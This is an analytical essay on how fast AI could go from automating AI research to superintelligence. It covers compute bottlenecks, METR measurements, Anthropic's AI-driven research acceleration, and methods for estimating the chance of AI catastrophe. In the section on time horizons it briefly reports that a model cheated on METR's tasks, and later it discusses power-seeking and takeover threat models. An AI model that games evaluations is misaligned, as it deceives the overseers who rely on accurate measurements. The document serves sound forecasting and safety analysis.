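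In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, replaced this method with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model focuses on research taste, which means skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. A laboratory with unlimited coders would still have to decide which experiments to run with its limited compute, so Kokotajlo and Lifland expect taste to drive any intelligence explosion. The main inputs are how much more a top researcher gets out of an experiment than a median one, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Lifland estimated the rate of improvement from data on how fast AI has passed through the human range on other measures, not from data on taste itself.

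With Lifland's median inputs, better research taste alone does not produce acceleration. Each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the last, whereas in the *AI 2027* model it took about 30% less time. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations. The model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of full coding automation and a 43% chance that it arrives within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model omits the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Full coding automation comes before AI can do all AI research, so the chance that takeoff itself lasts less than a year should be somewhat higher.

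Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on dates, and expects arguments about how to model takeoff to matter more than new measurements for now. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. But by the summer, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had added the time needed to train new models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. One forecaster also adjusted a quarter of the simulations so that going from full coding automation to AI that matches or exceeds top experts in virtually every field took at least six months, to allow for unforeseen delays.

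### Experiments need compute

If a laboratory's researchers can suddenly do 900 times as much thinking, they still have the same number of chips for testing their ideas. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same research for the least money will use more compute per researcher. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per researcher increases.

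If the elasticity is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1 they are complements. At zero they work only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. The usual formula gives these results if compute stays fixed and the two inputs start with equal weight:

| Elasticity | Research effort with 900 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
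|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 times | unlimited |
| 1 | 30 times | unlimited |
| 0.9 | 16 times | 512 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity in two ways, using data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The two methods gave opposite answers.

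The first calculation measures compute in raw operations. The price of an operation fell steeply relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more compute per employee that the estimated elasticity is 2.58. The second calculation measures compute in experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. The companies still shifted their spending from wages towards compute, as companies do when two inputs are complements and the relative price of one rises. The second estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

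The disagreement is about how large experiments need to be. If researchers can learn what they want from experiments of a fixed size, they can run more and more of them as operations get cheaper, and the first calculation is right. If an idea has to work at the scale of the latest model before anyone can rely on it, the second is closer.

The data can't settle this, because there are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the companies' research compute was not public. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which is a serious problem because the calculation is meant to measure how companies respond when such experiments become more expensive. Whitfill and Wu say that this estimate in particular could be badly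 wrong.

People who expect a fast takeoff reply that researchers can test ideas on small models and extrapolate, and that researchers with better taste waste fewer experiments. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by only 40%. Lifland adds that a laboratory with a vast supply of labour could switch to research that needs less compute. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

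An elasticity below 1 would also weaken the claim about months less than it first appears to. Whitfill and Wu show that it rules out unlimited acceleration, unless ideas are so easy to find that human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. But a short takeoff needs only a burst of fast progress. At an elasticity of 0.9, research effort can still rise 16-fold before the shortage of compute holds it back much further. At 0.5, it only doubles, which makes takeoff in months very unlikely.

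### Training runs, chips and power

If a new model takes three months to train, a six-month takeoff leaves time for only two. To fit six years of progress into those two models, each would have to improve on the one before by as much as o3 improved on GPT-3.5. Training runs have also been getting longer, although Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast by Emberson and Edelman that the longest runs will probably stop getting longer by around 2027.

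Davidson and Houlden reply that more efficient software can shorten training as well as improve models. They assume that the length of a run must halve each time the pace of progress doubles. If software efficiency previously had to double five times before the pace doubled, it now has to double six times, because one doubling goes to shortening the runs. This assumption changed none of their probabilities by more than about two percentage points. The AI Futures forecasters simulated the training run itself and found a larger effect, but still only a "somewhat slower takeoff". Laboratories can also improve a model's scaffold and fine-tuning between training runs, at least until those gains run out.

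Chip factories, data centres and power stations take much longer to build. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, because the same money buys roughly 1.5 times as much compute each year and investment in hardware rises about 2.5 times. At that rate, compute doubles every six months. A takeoff lasting less than a year would therefore have to rely mostly on software and on chips the laboratories already had when it began.

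This makes the supply of chips a poor objection to a takeoff that software alone can drive. But if software runs into diminishing returns, the pace depends on how fast new compute can be built. In some of the AI Futures simulations, the intelligence explosion stalls until more compute arrives. Kokotajlo suspects that a later start could mean a much faster takeoff, because many more chips will have accumulated by then.

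### Skills without a grader, and facts that take time

AI improves fastest where a computer can check its answers. Genewein and colleagues list some of the most striking results of 2026, most of them in such areas. AI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up under an outside force, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. It also helped translate Bun, a program of half a million lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. A computer can verify a formal proof or run a program's tests, but it has no comparable way to grade a business strategy or a legal judgement.

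AI research is in between. A training run produces a numerical score, which makes much of the work easy to grade. Choosing what to investigate for the next year is harder to grade, since the only real test is how the year turns out. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's model Opus 5 matches human experts in research taste. Those tasks had checkable answers, so the results weaken the objection but don't fully answer it.

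Other knowledge depends on events that take time. AI can already propose and rank new uses for existing drugs, but a faster computer does not make patients respond any sooner. Testing a new material for wear and finding out how a government reacts to a treaty also take time. These waits need not delay a superintelligent AI researcher, whose experiments run on computers. They matter more in the final five months of the *AI 2027* forecast, when that researcher becomes superintelligent in every other field. The AI Futures Project calls its own conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough", and that conversion is probably the weakest part of any forecast that takeoff will last only months.

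### The sceptics' general case

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis relies on implausible assumptions about growth, because good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up an entire process, and physical resources are finite. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance. He thinks the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim that needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered.

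His objections are strongest against an explosion that goes on for a very long time. Forecasters now include most of them in their models, and the result depends on the size of each effect. In chip research, for example, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Yet over the same period the number of transistors doubled about twenty times, while the number of researchers doubled only a little over four times. The returns ratio was therefore nearly 5, far above the threshold, even though ideas got much harder to find. However, Davidson and Houlden expect software's ratio to fall because they think most other fields have had worse returns.

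Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whose 2025 argument Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that an intelligence explosion could make algorithms much more than ten times as efficient. That would be a large gain, but a takeoff to superintelligence would probably need several gains of that size.

Progress since Thorstad wrote has been faster than a forecast of steadily diminishing gains would suggest. Kokotajlo notes that the growth of time horizons sped up after 2024. He leans towards the explanation that companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and cannot keep expanding it at the same rate. Compute was also growing during the acceleration, so it doesn't show whether software alone could sustain an explosion.

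In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventions change the world slowly. Companies must turn a new ability into useful products, and people must then reorganise their work around those products, which took decades with electricity. AI's commercial growth is some evidence against this view. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years. But high revenue does not prove that most firms have changed how they work, and a few years are too short to refute a claim about decades.

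Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies least to AI research. A laboratory can put a new model to work on its successor as soon as training ends, without persuading customers or waiting for hospitals to change their procedures. The argument applies much better to the period afterwards, when superintelligence would have to build things and get people to use them. It is quite possible that Narayanan and Kapoor are right about most of the economy and that takeoff inside a laboratory would still be short.

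In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues instead from past results. He wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed sustained, open-ended self-improvement. In experiments, he reported, modest gains had levelled off after a cycle or two, and people had devised every major new architecture. He also calculated that yearly research and development spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6.

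The exam results are weak evidence because scores are capped at 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach full marks, even if the models are improving faster than ever. El Louadi's wider claim that people supply the important ideas has held up poorly in mathematics and computer science, where AI found the core of several major results in 2026. The claim has held up better for the automation of AI research, which matters more for takeoff. Genewein and colleagues still describe that automation as having "only just begun", and finding new theorems doesn't show that AI systems can each build a better successor without human help.

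Still, the absence of such a series does little to show which side is right. Davidson and Houlden expect their explosion only after AI can do all AI research, so they and El Louadi predict much the same thing until then. The best available test of the forecasters has a similar weakness, because it covers only the period before takeoff. The *AI 2027* team judges that the world has moved at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Although the team graded its own work, that is a good result for a forecast many people thought absurd.

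### When "months" follows

The length of takeoff is the distance to superintelligence divided by the average speed of progress. If superintelligence is three years of progress beyond the first fully automated researcher, progress must average a little over three times its recent pace for takeoff to last less than a year. Davidson and Houlden think that is more likely than not. If superintelligence is ten years beyond, roughly where Davidson places the end of the *AI 2027* scenario, they put the chance of reaching it within a year at about one in five. They don't expect progress as fast as 30 years' worth in one year without a major new approach to AI. Readers can therefore expect a takeoff of months with some confidence if they count a very large, very fast team of expert researchers as superintelligence, but not if they require superiority in every field.

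A fast takeoff requires a large gain on the first day, a returns ratio that stays near or above 1 for long enough, researchers who can manage with the compute they have, and training runs that become shorter as the work speeds up. Takeoff will probably last years if the elasticity of substitution is near 0.5, if the returns ratio starts at 0.8, or if the final stage depends on trials in hospitals and factories.

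Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses to understand a new model, test its safety or consult a lawyer. Since the summer of 2026, the AI Futures forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If takeoff goes through six generations of models, and a laboratory tests each one for two months before letting it work on the next, the testing alone takes a year.

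## How much AI research AI already does

Whether superintelligence could arrive within months of today depends on how close the laboratories are to AI that can do all AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, note that some observers take AI's growing role in the laboratories as evidence that full automation is on the way. It is some evidence, but AI can take part in research in very different ways:

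1. AI speeds up human researchers, who still plan each project and do whatever AI can't.
2. AI runs whole projects, while people choose them and judge the results.
3. AI decides what to investigate, then designs and trains its successor alone.

Takeoff begins only when AI can do AI research without human help. A laboratory could automate 90% of its research and still be far from that point if nobody knows how to automate the rest.

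### Eight times as much code

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping on average eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. It also reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The figure counts lines of code, and a programmer who does a job in 100 lines has usually done it better than one who needs 800. People also use AI to write code for work they would not have bothered with before. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would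 not otherwise have happened, so the fixes did not speed up development of the next model by four years.

Faster coding speeds up research only as much as the other steps allow. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half on everything else. If coding becomes eight times as fast and the rest doesn't speed up, research as a whole becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, research would be only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than people can review it, so the company has started using Claude as a reviewer too. Anthropic tested the automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website.

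### What a time horizon measures

Anthropic also points out that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. This length is METR's time horizon, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR collects self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of them while being timed. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%. It was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

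A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work without help. AI usually finishes these tasks several times faster than people do. The people METR times have never seen the project before, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, so the model may not be able to do everything an employee who knows the project does in 12 hours. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

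During 2026, METR's tasks stopped being hard enough to measure the newest models reliably. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks in the set it adopted in January would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Switching to this set shortened the time horizon's estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, although the models were mostly the same. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out. METR gave up on a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

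In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements using much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace held, in about 20 months AI would be able to finish tasks that take a person a working year. Such an AI would be an extraordinary tool for a laboratory, but somebody would still have to set the tasks. Ord's point about infinite horizons also implies that even perfect reliability on tasks like METR's would not amount to superintelligence.

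### Is research itself going faster?

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little faith in an earlier survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and its own research had shown that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

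A randomised experiment avoids that problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run as fast as possible, and METR randomly assigned each of them an AI model. People with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone in the pilot had AI help, so it measured the gain from using a better model. The gain over working without AI could be much larger. But the pilot covered a single task that can be scored by timing the script, and most research can't be scored so easily.

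The best evidence about a whole laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

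Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

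METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast overall, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast, and if it is 1.4 times as fast, about 1.3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

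Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which differ in tone. In the public version, Anthropic described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

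Doubling the pace of progress would require speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If each supplies half and compute grows as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, though Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms also takes both researchers and compute for experiments, which matter equally in Cotra's simple model. Without extra compute, researchers must work four times as fast to double the rate of discovery, and nine times as fast to triple it. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final guess is that researchers must work about ten times as fast to double the overall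 pace of progress.

| What the figure describes | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Code per engineer at Anthropic, spring 2026 | 8 times |
| Research staff's estimate of their own output, March 2026 | 4 times |
| Staff's informal estimates, autumn 2026 | 12 times |
| Cotra's estimate for researchers' labour | about 10 times |
| METR's measurement of progress at Anthropic | 1.9 times |

Cotra finds it striking that ten is so close to what staff report, but the staff figures are informal.

 

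Her squaring step also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, but Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of that elasticity disagreed. At an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely fast researchers could not triple the rate of discovery without more compute for experiments. So either compute limits discovery less than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or AI has contributed less than METR believes.

Cotra and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, both observe that a naive extrapolation leads to full self-improvement or superintelligence within about a year. The extrapolation is naive because it extends about one year of data, mostly from tasks with clear answers, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The extrapolation is still a reason to take short timelines more seriously than before the assessment.

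### Whole projects

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which a team of Claude agents ran an entire research project on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

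Two people working a normal week put in about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as long. The agents' result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents only had to raise their score.

By September, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. The same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Elon Musk said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less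 in the loop" in improving xAI's Grok models. All of this is in tension with the more restrained view of Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

These descriptions are hard to compare, because the companies define self-improvement differently and choose what to publish. In October, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a report offering a rare look at how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers. Researchers outside the companies disagree about how much progress they have made. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that experiments in getting models to train new AI systems had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute and strongly opposes the effort, thinks the companies are now much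 closer to such leaps.

### Who chooses the problems?

AI is already superhuman at some parts of research. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. People had already stated the problem precisely, as they had for the mathematical proofs of 2026.

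AI models do much worse at work that depends on judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, an ordinary part of AI research, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

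Anthropic has tried to measure its models' judgement using its own research sessions. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It preferred Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' ideas only about 20% of the time. If researchers take a wrong turn at one decision in ten, the model would have the better idea at only about a quarter of all decisions.

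Anthropic replies that judgement may matter less than people think. It argues that big new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if AI never learned to choose good problems, each researcher could direct far more work than before. This is a good reason to expect research to keep getting faster, but it does little to show that AI could replace the researchers, since a laboratory that runs a hundred times as many experiments has to choose among a hundred times as many results. Anthropic already has more ideas and projects than it can pursue.

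The strongest evidence against dismissing AI's judgement is how quickly its other abilities have improved. On Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, though Claude also graded the results. Research judgement may improve in the same way, but nobody can yet use that trend to predict when.

### Recognising AI that works alone

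The leading laboratories have AI that speeds up researchers and runs some projects under their direction, but they do not appear to have AI that can replace researchers. Anthropic said in June that it had not reached full self-improvement. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, before its release. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

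A faster pace would not by itself show that this had changed, because a company can double its pace while people still choose every project. AI working entirely alone could also make slow progress at first if it were short of compute. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Cotra believes the company has already crossed it, and Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

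Liu and colleagues distinguish an AI system from its "improver", the process that proposes changes to the system, evaluates them and decides which to keep. A better test for the final stage follows from this distinction. A laboratory could give a model a fixed amount of compute and let it plan, train and evaluate a successor, without people choosing the experiments or correcting its mistakes. It would then give the successor the same compute and starting point. If the successor produced a better model than the first model had, across the range of skills that AI research needs, AI would be improving its own ability to improve AI.

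Before that, people at the laboratories should notice their decisions mattering less. They would overrule the AI's choice of experiments less often, and when they did, the results would be no better. Laboratories could now record how often staff overrule the AI and how the results compare. Publishing both figures would show more about how close takeoff is than another count of lines of code.

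## How probabilities of AI catastrophe are produced

The third premise, that the chance of an existential catastrophe is at least about one percent, rests on people's judgement, even when the figure comes from a survey of thousands of people or from multiplying a long series of probabilities. Nobody can estimate this chance by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires, because nobody has built a superintelligence and humanity has never died out.

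The closest substitute for counting is to compare the arrival of superintelligence with similar past events. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried several comparisons and got estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for human extinction by 2070. One comparison is with inventions that once looked threatening, none of which has killed everyone. Under a standard statistical rule, if there have been n such inventions, the chance that the next one kills everyone is 0.5/(n + 1). That is 6.25% if seven past inventions count as threatening, 1% if 49 do, and about 0.6% if 80 do, and there is no correct way to count them. Other comparisons differ even more. Asteroids, engineered diseases and other known threats suggest a chance of at most 0.056%, while the share of animals that died out after meeting a newly capable species was as high as 67%. Freitas-Groff offers these estimates as a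 starting point and encourages people to adjust them by intuition.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading venues. They gave different people different questions about the worst outcomes:

| Outcome in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
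|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI causes extinction or such disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, assuming AI that beats people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 45 and 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.3%, but without the two highest answers the mean would be 6%. If those two answers were 100% instead, the mean would rise to nearly 25% and the median would stay at 5%. The real answers to the first question were spread similarly. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports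 that the middle 90% of them ranged from 0% to 70%.

Which average to use depends on how to interpret the high answers. Someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because it is the probability you get by picking a researcher at random and believing them. But if some people wrote 50% because they had no idea, the mean gives their answers far too much weight. Either way, most respondents gave at least 5%. This shows that belief in a one-percent risk is not fringe among AI researchers, but it is much weaker evidence that the belief is true.

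One reason for doubt is that the answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet respondents gave it higher probabilities. The fourth question was conditional on the AI existing, which should raise the estimate, but its mean was the lowest. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which probably made them put less on each extreme. Grace and colleagues also describe an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell almost a million-fold when the question included examples of very unlikely events. They think researchers' quantitative training may reduce this effect.

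The estimates also depend on who answers. Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 50.5% on a version of the first question among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Knowledge of machine learning may not make an estimate much more reliable, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher numbers. They may have learned something others had missed, or they may have studied the risks because they were already worried.

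The survey also provides little evidence about a takeoff lasting only months. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people within two years of beating them at every task, and a 60% chance that it would within thirty years. Most respondents who feared a catastrophe probably weren't picturing one that follows a sudden jump to superintelligence.

AI Impacts, which runs the survey, repeated it in 2024. In October 2025, its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon".

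In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the first question and got a median of 10%. Their answers varied far less than the researchers' did. This adds almost nothing to the evidence, because the models' training data includes the surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned polls, experts or forecasters. If a chatbot's p(doom) matches the experts' estimates, it probably derives from them.

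### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022 for specialists in various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) give the median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100: 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% among general specialists in existential risk. Each expert group was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median is wide, from about 0.5% to 10%.

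The superforecasters' record is a reason to take them seriously, but they earned it on questions that were resolved soon. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be compatible with both 0.38% and 3%, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it went extinct. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's follow-up to the tournament, still treats it as an open question whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks. The tournament's questions about 2030 should help to answer it.

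For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI to debate it. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or an economic or population collapse lasting at least a million years. Neither estimate includes a takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy but with no say in their future, which many people also fear.

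The nearest successor to the tournament is the institute's continuing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios:

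| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, which already looks unlikely now that AI runs whole research projects under supervision. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. These estimates include disasters from which humanity would recover, so they should be higher than estimates of extinction, but they exclude a loss of control in which nobody dies. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause at least one event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. A newspaper could fairly call any of these outcomes a "catastrophe" and, depending on which it chose, report the experts' figure for 2050 as 1%, 5% or 62%.

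Forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and lead governments to act. Experts who expected such warnings gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. A career in machine learning does not specially prepare someone to make this political judgement.

Experts have a poor record of forecasting even technical progress. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving famous open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI only a 30% chance of solving one of the prize problems by 2040. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. People who underestimate the speed of AI progress this badly may also be underestimating its dangers, though the first error doesn't imply the second.

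### Multiplying steps

Another method is to break the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each one if all the earlier steps have happened, and multiply. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in 2021 for AI that seeks power over people. His six estimates were:

- 65% that by 2070 developers will be able to build AI that plans and acts skilfully in the world
- 80% that they will have strong incentives to build it
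- 40% that a safe version will be much harder to build than an unsafe one that still looks attractive
- 65% that some of these systems will then do enormous damage by seeking power
- 40% that this will end with nearly everyone losing power for good
- 95% that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe

The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

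A shorter chain shows how easily the total moves. Each estimate in this table assumes that the steps above it have happened:

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligence by 2040 | 35% | 50% | 75% |
| It pursues goals its developers did not intend | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| People fail to notice and correct this in time | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| It causes an existential catastrophe | 10% | 25% | 50% |
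| **Product** | **0.08%** | **1.1%** | **11.3%** |

The high column adds 25 percentage points to each middle estimate, and the low column subtracts 15. For the last three steps, the gap between the two columns is roughly the difference between calling something unlikely and calling it an even bet. No experiment could show which column is right, yet the high total is more than 140 times the low one. Either 1 percent or 10 percent would be a reasonable result from this method.

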